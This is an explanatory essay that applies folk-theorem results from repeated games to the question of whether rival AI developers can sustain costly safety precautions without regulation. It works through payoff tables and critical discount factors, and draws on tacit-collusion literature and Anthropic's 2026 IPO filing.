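# Folk-theorem conditions for sustaining safety restraint among rival firms

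## What does the folk theorem say, and how does it apply to safety precautions?

In game theory, a folk theorem describes the conduct rivals can sustain when they interact repeatedly. In a single encounter, each may do best by acting selfishly. If they expect to meet again, each can make its future behaviour depend on what the other does now, and selfishness may no longer be the best choice. The result is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the basic version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Several versions now exist, with different assumptions and proofs. Economists have mostly used them to explain how firms keep prices high without a legally enforceable contract.

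AI companies face a similar problem. A developer (a firm that builds frontier AI models) that spends two months testing a model, or delays its next training run, may fall behind a rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", by which he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Leaders of other American AI firms soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify one obstacle, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. They then study when profit-maximizing firms could still slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. The folk theorems are the standard starting point for such questions.

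For these theorems, a firm shows restraint when it keeps costly precautions that it could profitably drop in the short run. Developing more slowly than it could is one such precaution.

### Two developers and a single encounter

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose between being careful and hasty. A careful firm runs all its tests and delays release until it has fixed the problems it finds. A hasty firm skips much of this work and releases sooner. The numbers below are illustrative profits, with firm A's profit first in each cell.

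| | B careful | B hasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **A hasty** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If firm B is careful, firm A earns 10 by being careful too and 15 by being hasty, perhaps because it reaches customers months earlier. If B is hasty, A earns 2 by being careful and 6 by being hasty too. A therefore earns more by being hasty whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms are hasty and earn 6 each, although they would each earn 10 if both were careful.

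This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), such games have T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator. Here the payoffs are 15 > 10 > 6 > 2. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither firm gains by changing its own action alone. Promising beforehand to be careful doesn't change this if the firms act only once, because each still earns 5 more by breaking its promise when the other keeps it.

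### What repetition adds

Now suppose the two firms face the same choices and payoffs in every period, say once per generation of models. Game theorists call the single-period contest the stage game and the whole sequence the repeated game. A strategy in the repeated game is a plan that specifies an action in each period for every possible history of play, so B's choice next period can depend on what A does in this one.

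Firms value profits less the further off they are. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A firm that earns x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on values the stream at x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …, so a steady 10 per period forever is worth 10/(1 − δ). Multiplying the total by (1 − δ) converts it to an average payoff per period, which can be compared directly with payoffs in the stage game. Firms can discount future profits because earlier profits earn interest or because the game might end. John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of ending after each round has the same effect as a fixed interest rate.

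According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash made that remark in written comments on a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. There he also described what game theorists now call the grim strategy, the simplest trigger strategy. A player using a trigger strategy keeps restraint until someone deviates (drops restraint while the rival keeps it), then switches to a stated punishment. Under the grim strategy, the punishment for a single deviation is haste forever.

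If δ = 0.9 and the rival plays the grim strategy, a firm that stays careful earns 10 in every period, worth 100 in total. If it deviates, it earns 15 at once and 6 in every later period, worth 15 + 54 = 69, so it stays careful. At δ = 0.5 the two totals are 20 and 21, so it deviates. The critical discount factor, δ*, lies between these two values of δ and is the lowest at which staying careful is worth at least as much as deviating.

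A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it, and a firm may threaten something it would not want to carry out. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no firm gains by departing after any history, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the plan. The grim strategy meets this condition in the careful/hasty game. Once someone has deviated, each firm expects the other to be hasty from then on. Against a hasty rival, a firm earns 6 by being hasty and 2 by being careful, so carrying out the threat is its best reply.

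### The theorems of 1971 and 1986

The argument works far beyond this one table of payoffs. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general version. Take any stage game with a Nash equilibrium that pays each player i the amount eᵢ. Take also any set of feasible payoffs vᵢ, meaning payoffs that the players can reach by some combination of actions or by averaging over several. The theorem then runs:

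> If vᵢ > eᵢ for every player i, there is a number δ₀ < 1 such that, for every δ between δ₀ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is vᵢ.

In words, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a one-shot equilibrium.

The proof takes a few lines. Everyone plays the actions that yield the vᵢ until somebody deviates, and after that everyone plays the one-shot equilibrium forever. Let bᵢ be the most that player i can earn in the single period of its deviation. In average terms, player i has no reason to deviate as long as

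vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)bᵢ + δeᵢ.

As δ approaches 1, the first term on the right approaches zero and the right-hand side approaches eᵢ, which is less than vᵢ. So enough patience outweighs the one-time gain for any finite bᵢ. The threat is credible for the same reason as before, since by definition no player can gain by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

Friedman had markets in mind from the start. He wrote that oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, "may profitably be viewed as a supergame", his word for an endless sequence of ordinary games. He thought the usual notion of a threat made no sense in such games and preferred to speak of "temptation".

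His punishment is a mild one, though. It only puts the players back where they would have been without any cooperation, and rivals can sometimes do worse than that to a deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, worked out how far harsher punishment can reach. Their floor is the minimax payoff, mᵢ. It is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i when i responds as well as it can:

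mᵢ = min over the others' actions of (max over i's own actions of i's payoff).

No equilibrium can give a player less than this on average, because the player can always secure mᵢ by looking after itself. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with enough patience everything above the floor is possible:

> For any feasible payoffs with vᵢ > mᵢ for every i, there is a number δ₀ < 1 such that, for every δ between δ₀ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs vᵢ.

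The theorem holds as stated for two players. For three or more, it adds a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs above the floor to have as many dimensions as there are players.

The hard part of the proof is ensuring that players have an incentive to punish. Holding a rival to its minimax payoff may reduce the punisher's own payoff more than the rival's. Earlier theorists, who assumed no discounting, solved this by threatening anyone who shirks a punishment with a longer one, anyone who shirks that with a still longer one, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this approach can fail when players discount, because punishments in the distant future carry little weight today and lengthening them adds very little to the threat.

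For two players, they instead used a punishment in which both players minimax each other for a set number of periods after any deviation, then return to the original plan. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment has to be long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, but short enough that going through it is still better than receiving mᵢ forever.

Three players may have no set of actions that minimaxes all of them at once. In that case the others minimax only the deviator, and afterwards each punisher receives a small bonus per period for the rest of the game. The dimension condition makes this bonus possible. If the players' payoffs always move together, nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator as well. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example with three players who always receive identical payoffs. Any two can hold the third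 to 0 in the stage game, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

The 1986 theorem adds nothing for the two developers in the game as it stands. The worst B can do to A is to be hasty, and A's best reply then earns 6, so A's minimax payoff equals its payoff in the one-shot equilibrium. The theorem would matter if developers could punish a deviator more severely than by all being hasty. An industry with several developers would probably meet the theorem's dimensionality condition, since a firm that is hasty alone gains while the others lose, so their profits don't all rise and fall together.

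### What the theorems leave open

Both results show that restraint can be an equilibrium among patient firms, but permanent haste remains an equilibrium too. If A expects B to be hasty in every period whatever A does, being careful lowers A's payoff by 4 per period and brings no later benefit. The same is true for B. If both firms expect this of each other, both will be hasty and their expectations will prove correct at every discount factor, however close to 1.

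Many arrangements in between are also possible. The firms could take turns being the only hasty one, which gives each an average of about 8.5. Or both could be careful for three periods and A alone hasty in the fourth, which gives A about 11.25 and B about 8. A patient B would accept this if the alternative were 6. Rasmusen (1992) described the folk theorem as simply the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes.

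So the folk theorem cannot be used to forecast what firms will do. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition directorate, says of ordinary industries that theory identifies the possible equilibria but does not predict which of them will emerge. Newer work on AI has the same limitation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk of disaster lies in a middle range, racing at full speed and pacing development to safety progress are both equilibria. The theorems don't explain how firms would settle on one of them.

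They also depend on the game having no known final period. If both developers knew that period 100 was the last, both would rush in that period, just as they would in a single encounter. Restraint in period 99 would then protect no future cooperation, so they would rush in that period too, and so on back to the start. According to *Refundable Deposits* (2026), players in a game with a fixed end can recover every payoff that Friedman's theorem supports if they first put up deposits. Without deposits or a similar device, the argument fails for games like this one when the players know the final date.

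### From prices to precautions

The best-developed application of the folk theorem is tacit collusion, in which rivals coordinate without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to react if it deviates. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that this need not involve communication between the firms or collusion in the legal sense. In their basic example, two firms with the same unit cost sell the same good, hold the price above cost and split the profit. Either could cut its price slightly and take the entire profit for one period, but after that both would sell at cost and make no profit.

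Relabel the actions and this becomes the game between the two developers.

| Prices | Precautions | Payoffs in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms hold a high price | Both keep costly precautions | 10 each |
| One firm cuts its price | One firm cuts corners | 15 for that firm, 2 for its rival |
| Price war | General haste | 6 each |

The tests for a working threat also apply to safety precautions. Ivaldi and colleagues require that retaliation hurt the deviator enough to deter it, and that the firms have an interest in retaliating after a deviation. General haste lowers a deviator's payoff from 10 to 6 in every later period, and it meets the second requirement because haste is the best reply to haste.

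The parallel between pricing and safety precautions is loose in at least two places, most obviously in visibility. A price is a number that a seller must tell its customers even if it hides it from competitors, while safety work happens inside the firm and takes many forms. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, conceded that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly, and that a company might fall short unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety. They added that measuring an AI system's safety may be extremely difficult even for people who understand the technical details. A trigger strategy responds to a deviation, so it is harder to use for two firms that sincerely disagree about whether a skipped test was one than for two petrol stations that can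 see each other's posted prices.

Keeping precautions also differs from keeping prices high in who benefits. Firms that keep prices high gain at their customers' expense, whereas firms that keep precautions pay for them, and much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its passengers. A price war is mostly good for consumers, but a race to cut safety is not, so the theory that gives competition authorities reason to worry about cartels also describes something the public might want here.

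The 10 in the table includes only what the developers gain from mutual care, such as sales, avoided lawsuits and the industry's good reputation. If most of the benefit goes to outsiders, that payoff could fall below the 6 each firm gets from mutual haste. The firms would then face no dilemma, since both would prefer mutual haste, and no folk theorem could support mutual care, because each firm would earn less from it than it could secure on its own.

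This case arises in the stage game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where a lone unsafe player earns 2.4, two unsafe players earn 2 each, two safe players earn 1 each and a lone safe player earns 0.6. Game theorists call that ordering Deadlock. The game becomes a social dilemma only because danger builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better by being safe once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. The ordering 15 > 10 > 6 > 2 is also an assumption about the industry, and the results that follow from it depend on developers preferring that everyone take precautions rather than that everyone rush.

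### AI safety as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, believed that many companies do have that preference. Their paper is an early statement of AI safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The companies end up in much the same order as before, but with riskier systems. This argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues admitted that AI may not offer one, since latecomers to a market can learn from the leader's research and often do better.

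They wrote the choice as a two-by-two game and gave a condition for cooperating. Let p be a firm's confidence that its rival will cooperate, and let a, b, c and d be its payoffs from mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection. The firm cooperates if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each of their five factors moves one term of this inequality.

| Factor | What it means | In the careful/hasty game |
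| --- | --- | --- |
| High Trust | More confidence that the rival will cooperate | Raise p |
| Shared Upside | More value in mutual cooperation | Raise the 10 |
| Low Exposure | Less loss from cooperating alone | Raise the 2 |
| Low Advantage | Less gain from exploiting a cooperator | Lower the 15 |
| Shared Downside | More loss from mutual defection | Lower the 6 |

Liability for accidents lowers the payoffs of 15 and 6 in the table, while customers who pay more for safe products raise the payoffs of 10 and 2.

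Trust is the exception, because no level of it is enough to make care the better choice in a single encounter. With these numbers, haste beats care by 4 + p, where p is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being careful. More trust slightly strengthens the incentive for haste, because a firm gains a little more from haste against a careful rival than against a hasty one.

Care can become the best reply to care when the game is repeated. Suppose each firm chooses between the grim strategy and permanent haste, with δ = 0.9. Two grim players earn 100 each, and two hasty ones earn 60 each. If one firm is grim and the other hasty, the hasty firm earns 69 and the grim one 56. A firm should therefore choose the grim strategy if it thinks there is more than a 4/35 chance, or about 11 percent, that its rival will too. Askell and colleagues did not do this calculation, but they remarked that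 a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. They thought that their one-shot table erred on the side of pessimism.

A firm deciding whether to abandon established restraint compares totals of 100 and 69, which depend on the payoffs of 10, 15 and 6 but not on the 2 it would get for being careful alone. That risk matters when a firm is deciding whether to start being careful and can't yet be sure of its rival, but not once both expect restraint to continue. A policy that protects lone cooperators would therefore help start restraint but do little to sustain it.

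Askell and colleagues did not build a formal model of the repeated game, and Fudenberg and Koh list their paper among those that analyse AI competition without one. Askell and colleagues also warn that if AI progress is very fast, responsible development may look more like a one-shot game than a repeated one.

Many precautions can be explained without the folk theorem. If a test costs a developer 1 and saves it 3 in lost sales and legal claims, the developer will run it whatever its rivals do. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economics of product safety, in which the market rewards the safer firm when customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and care about the difference. Liability and regulation add to the reward. They use this to explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not abandoned testing, since a company that sells a dangerous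 drug bears the costs.

For AI, they expected these incentives to be weaker. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model, just as airline passengers can't inspect the flight software. The harm may fall on third parties, and after a large enough accident neither the company nor its insurer could cover the losses. For precautions that these incentives don't reward, a developer has to consider what its rivals are doing and what they would do if it stopped taking those precautions.

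## How much must firms value the future?

The critical discount factor for the two developers comes from comparing what a firm earns on each path under the grim strategy. If it stays careful forever, its total is

10/(1 − δ).

If it deviates now, it earns 15 once and 6 in every later period:

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Staying careful is worth at least as much when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

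Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to 9δ ≥ 5. So δ* = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Checking a deviation in the current period is enough. A firm that plans to deviate in period 7 will face the same comparison then, because every period of unbroken restraint is alike. This game has no harsher punishment that could bring the threshold below 5/9.

The same steps work for any payoffs T (deviating alone), R (mutual restraint) and P (mutual haste):

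δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from deviating, here 5. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the 4 that a deviator loses in each later period. In Ivaldi and colleagues' price-fixing example, where the whole profit is set at 1, the formula gives δ* = (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 0) = 1/2.

| Change to the example | T | R | P | δ* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 10 | 6 | 0.56 |
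| Lone haste pays more | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Mutual care pays more | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Mutual haste pays more | 15 | 10 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Mutual haste pays less | 15 | 10 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Each hasty firm pays 2 in damages | 13 | 10 | 4 | 0.33 |

Restraint is harder to sustain when T is higher and easier when R is higher. A higher P also makes it harder, because the punishment for breaking restraint is all firms rushing, and a milder punishment deters less. Damages for accidents help by lowering both T and P.

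Multiplying all three payoffs by a thousand leaves δ* unchanged, so the huge sums at stake in AI don't by themselves make restraint harder. Restraint becomes harder if the payoff from leading alone grows proportionally more than the payoff from sharing the market.

When δ is below 5/9, the firms can't sustain mutual care in every period, but they may still be able to take turns being the only hasty one. The firm whose turn it is to be careful earns 2 now, 15 next period, 2 after that and so on. If it refuses, it earns 6 in every period. It prefers to take its turn if 2 + 15δ ≥ 6 + 6δ, which means δ ≥ 4/9. At δ = 0.5, turn-taking can therefore be an equilibrium even though mutual care can't. This is a weak safety policy, since one firm is hasty in every period.

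### Interest, response time and the chance of an ending

A discount factor of 0.56 sounds like an easy test. Whether it is depends on what goes into δ:

δ = q · exp(−rΔ).

Here r is the continuously compounded yearly interest rate, Δ is the length of a period in years, and q is the probability that the contest is still going when the next period starts. The exponential term is the value today of a dollar received in Δ years. If the contest stops, the rival can no longer punish anyone, so the formula gives no weight to what comes afterwards.

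In this formula, the period length Δ is the time rivals need to respond to a deviation. It matters because the deviator earns the 15 for that long before its profit drops to 6.

If the annual interest rate is 10 percent and rivals respond within a quarter of a year, the discount factor is exp(−0.10 × 0.25), or about 0.975, before allowing for any chance that the interaction ends. This is far above the minimum needed to sustain restraint.

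Now suppose rivals need two years and the contest has a 70 percent chance of surviving each year. Then q = 0.7² = 0.49, the interest term is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, and δ is about 0.40. Mutual restraint and taking turns both fail. The table gives δ for other combinations, all at 10 percent interest.

| Rivals respond after | Contest never ends | 90% yearly survival | 70% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
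| 3 months | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first column shows that ordinary interest rates do little to weaken restraint. If the game has no chance of ending, a 10 percent rate would break restraint only if rivals took almost six years to respond. If they responded quarterly, the rate would have to exceed 230 percent a year. Ivaldi and colleagues get a similar result for two price-fixing firms, which can hold their price as long as interest stays below 100 percent per period.

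Slow responses do far more harm to cooperation. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if firms can react only every T periods, the discount factor they need per period to sustain collusion rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T), which is 0.84 for T = 4 and 0.92 for T = 8. They mention that the US government exploited this by buying vaccines in bulk. Fewer, larger auctions gave each bidder more to gain from undercutting its rivals and made those rivals wait longer to retaliate.

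The chance that the game ends enters the same formula. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* bases its discount factor entirely on this chance. The game ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later round, so δ = 0.8 and a game lasts nine rounds on average. Real developers have to guess this probability, which the experimenters were able to choose.

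If the contest ends at a constant yearly rate λ, restraint holds as long as rivals respond within

Δ* = ln(1/δ*)/(r + λ),

which is 0.59/(r + λ) years in the example. At 70 percent yearly survival, λ is about 0.36 and the longest tolerable response time is around 15 months.

### How patient are AI developers?

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 made public some of the relevant facts about the company. These facts bear on r, Δ and q to different degrees, but none measures δ directly.

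A firm that lives from one funding round to the next may not be able to afford a slow quarter, even if slowing down would pay over ten years. Anthropic has gone back to investors often, raising $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion by May, according to the Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reported that its November listing brought in more than $100 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

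Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, wrote that the large AI companies need the IPO money because their revenue, though massive, isn't keeping pace with spending. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described a stronger financial position based on the same filing. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

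Both can be right, because most of the bills are still to come. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, put Anthropic's fixed or minimum commitments for computing power at nearly $266 billion, about twice its cash. One set of agreements, with SpaceX's AI arm, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. During a two-month delay to a model, Anthropic would then owe about $6 billion under those agreements, or about 5 percent of its cash, and could still use the computers to serve customers. Anthropic looks able to afford that. A year's delay with customers leaving would be harder to survive, and a firm that expects to fail if it slows down has a low q whatever its interest rate.

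Capital became more expensive during the autumn. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* described higher borrowing costs and a fall in some investors' valuations of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. If the whole fall came from investors discounting a constant stream of profits more heavily, which is unrealistic, their discount rate would have risen by a third, say from 10 to 13.3 percent, and δ with a quarterly response would have slipped from 0.975 to 0.967.

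### Shareholders and executives

Anthropic's shareholders mostly can't replace its managers over a bad quarter. That power is why people commonly worry that stock listings shorten a company's horizon. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its stated mission and the people it affects alongside shareholders' financial interests.

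Anthropic's public shareholders have votes, but the founders can outvote them whenever the founders act together. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) overstated this slightly when it said that public shareholders would have "zero voice". Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and notes that they could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

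This arrangement protects managers who want to look far ahead, but an executive's own horizon can still be shorter than the company's. If the manager in the example with 70 percent yearly survival also has a 25 percent chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens to the firm afterwards, effective survival drops to about 53 percent, and the longest tolerable response time falls from 15 months to between nine and ten. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, according to WKNO, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. The sale alone is weak evidence about their horizons, which depend more on the shares they kept.

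A protected board can also be patient and still refuse to slow development first. On Mowshowitz's reading, the filing commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, but the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

### How soon could rivals respond?

Customers seem to switch models quickly. Grandhi reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter, and that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut back as competing models improve. If a hasty firm's advantage lasts only until its rival's next release, six months is a reasonable first guess for Δ. With a 10 percent interest rate, restraint would then hold if the contest had at least a 34 percent chance each year of continuing.

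The revenue figure shows that models age fast, but it is weaker evidence that rivals catch up fast. Some customers will have switched from an older Anthropic model to a newer one, and in a business growing by about 50 percent a quarter, much of the spending is new anyway.

The response time also depends on what the rival must do to respond. It can skip tests on its own next model within weeks, but it may need years to match a competitor's much larger model if it lacks the chips. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that developers must book much of their computing capacity years in advance. The same rivals could therefore have a Δ of a few months for skipping tests and two years for abandoning a limit on the size of training runs. Restraint on testing would then be easier to sustain than restraint on training size.

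All these figures start the clock when the rival learns of the deviation. Any detection lag comes on top.

### Will the contest last?

How long developers expect the contest to last could do the most to undermine restraint, and it is also the hardest quantity to observe. Many people in the industry expect AI systems that transform the economy, perhaps by taking over AI research, and such systems might end the contest in its present form. In the example, a developer that expects the contest to last another ten years on average can sustain restraint if rivals respond within about three years. If it expects five years, rivals must respond within about two. If it expects one year, they must respond within a little over six months, which is close to the rough guess for the interval between models.

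The evidence is mixed on how long Anthropic expects its contest with rivals to last. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning building AI systems that improve their successors, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A firm that believes this has reason to think the contest may be short. But the Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally that puts Anthropic's agreements at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some of them are conditional.

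Long contracts are only weak evidence of a high q. They suggest that Anthropic expects to need a lot of computing power in the 2030s, but it would need that power whether it was still competing with several equals or had already beaten them.

The average length of the contest doesn't determine whether restraint can last, because the formula assumes the same chance of an ending in every year. Suppose developers all believe that the contest is safe for three years, but that it then becomes so likely to end that no restraint can last. Restraint then fails in year three, as it would in a known final period, and so it also fails in every earlier year. Uncertainty about the end date helps as long as the chance of an ending never gets that high.

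### What a patience condition leaves out

The theorem's conclusion that sufficiently patient developers can cooperate is only as reliable as its model of the future they value. The calculation above assumes that q stays the same whatever the firms do. That is reasonable if the contest might end because of a new law or an outsider's invention, but much less so if haste makes an ending more likely, either by giving the hasty firm a lasting lead or by causing a disaster.

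The folk theorem also treats a developer as a single decision-maker with a stable plan, who weighs profits ten years away by a consistent formula. A company whose leaders badly want to be first may deviate even when restraint would be worth more by that formula. The theorem assumes that firms put long-term survival ahead of short-term gains, but whether they will is much of the problem.

Automatic penalties would shorten Δ. If a shared scheme cut off a deviator's access to some jointly owned resource within a month, δ in the example with 70 percent yearly survival would be about 0.96. But the scheme would have to detect the deviation first, and a developer that trained a small model below the detection limit could scale it up later.

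New entrants can also make restraint harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an outsider that wipes out both firms with probability ρ in each period, which reduces their effective discount factor to (1 − ρ)δ. With the developers' payoffs, a ρ above 4/9 makes mutual restraint impossible even at an interest rate of zero. Entrants that don't wipe out the firms can still weaken restraint by reducing the profits that make it worthwhile. Grandhi reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are narrowing the gap with the leading closed models and putting pressure on prices. If these models reduce the payoff from mutual care from 10 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, δ* rises from 0.56 to 0.78.

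## What if the contest can be won, or its stakes keep changing?

The 5/9 threshold assumes that the two developers face the same payoff table in every period. AI development may not fit this assumption, because the contest could have a foreseeable end, one breakthrough could be worth far more than an ordinary release, or a firm could get so far ahead that its rivals can no longer hurt it.

### Working back from the last period

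If both developers know that period 100 is the last, restraint fails in that period, then in period 99, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It holds at any discount factor, because a firm's future payoff is the same whatever it does now. In period 99, for example, that future payoff is worth 6δ, and adding 6δ to every cell of the payoff table doesn't change which action has the higher payoff.

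The argument works only if everyone can identify the last period, since an uncertain end only lowers δ. Behaviour in that period must also be independent of what came before. This holds in the careful/hasty game, which has only one equilibrium when firms play it once. But suppose each firm can also start a price war by selling its models below cost. A firm that does this earns 0 whether or not its rival does the same, and a rival that doesn't loses 1. The single-period game now has two equilibria, mutual haste at 6 each and a mutual price war at 0 each, and the firms can choose between them based on past behaviour. They agree to be careful through period 99 and hasty in period 100, but to wage a price war until the end if anyone deviates. At δ = 0.9, a firm in period 99 gets 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4 by being careful and 15 by deviating, so restraint lasts through period 99.

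Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the players' minimax floors. The main condition is that every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single-period game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened this condition by showing that it can be enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at first, if the others can use the threat of the lower one to create a second payoff for another player, and so on through the group.

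A little doubt about the rival's motives can also stop the unravelling. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, gave each player a small chance of being "irrational", meaning indifferent among all outcomes and so willing to carry out any punishment. That small chance restores the folk theorem if the game is long enough. A developer whose founders might punish a breach even at a loss could have the same effect.

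An endless game doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In another example from Benoît and Krishna, no period is certain to be the last, but the discount factor falls over time towards 1/2. The players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for a lone cooperator. If a lone defector earns 5, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 3/5. The players know that the discount factor will eventually drop below this, so cooperation unravels backwards from that point and never starts, even if the drop is very far away. If a lone defector earns 4, the threshold is 1/2. The discount factor always stays above that, and the players can cooperate fully if it falls slowly enough.

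This matters if developers think the contest is becoming more likely to end each year. They may still be able to keep part of their restraint, because most precautions come in degrees. Suppose a firm that takes precautions at level e pays a cost of e² and gives its rival a benefit of e. If both choose e, each earns e − e². A firm that drops its precautions earns e for one period and nothing afterwards, so by the formula (T − R)/(T − P) the critical discount factor is

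δ* = [e − (e − e²)]/e = e.

The best common level, e = 0.5, needs δ of at least 0.5, but a level of 0.1 needs only 0.1. As δ falls, the firms can therefore reduce their precautions instead of dropping them. Bernheim and Dasgupta, whose 1995 result Benoît and Krishna include in their synthesis, showed that some graded cooperation can survive even if the chance of continuing falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. Even a chance that halves every period meets this condition. However, the remaining precautions may be tiny by the time they matter most.

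### Growth, booms and a single large temptation

Steady growth makes restraint easier, because later profits are larger than the profit from deviating today. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if a market grows at rate g per period, the firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 + g)δ. If all the developers' payoffs grow at the same rate, then

δ* = 5/(9(1 + g)).

The threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.46 if the market grows by 20 percent per period, and rises to 0.69 if it shrinks by 20 percent per period. Ivaldi and colleagues add, however, that competition authorities often treat growth as an obstacle to collusion. They suggest this is because growing markets attract new firms. Where entry is hard, the direct effect of growth may be stronger.

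Uneven growth is less helpful. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, studied firms that sell the same good and see demand before setting each period's price. A firm that undercuts the others during a boom takes all of an unusually large market. The punishment comes later, when demand will on average be ordinary, so the temptation to undercut rises with today's demand while the threatened punishment stays the same.

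For the two developers at δ = 0.9, mutual care from the next period on is worth 90 today and mutual haste is worth 54. A firm that deviates loses the difference of 36, plus the 10 it would have earned from mutual care this period. Restraint therefore holds only if being hasty alone earns no more than 10 + 36 = 46 this period. The usual 15 is well below that, but a developer that expects to earn 50 by releasing one particular model first will deviate.

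If a boom instead multiplies all of this period's payoffs in the table by m, the gain from deviating is 5m, and restraint holds as long as m is no more than 7.2. So a general surge in demand for AI threatens restraint less than an opportunity that pays only the firm that seizes it first.

Rotemberg and Saloner found that firms can keep colluding when a boom creates a large temptation to undercut each other. They can lower their price during the boom, which leaves less to gain by undercutting it, and raise it again afterwards. In a simpler version where firms can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price, they charge the competitive price while demand is high. Their evidence includes railroad price wars in the 1880s, a price war among car makers in the 1950s and cement prices that tended to fall when the economy grew. The common view at the time was that price wars happened in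 recessions.

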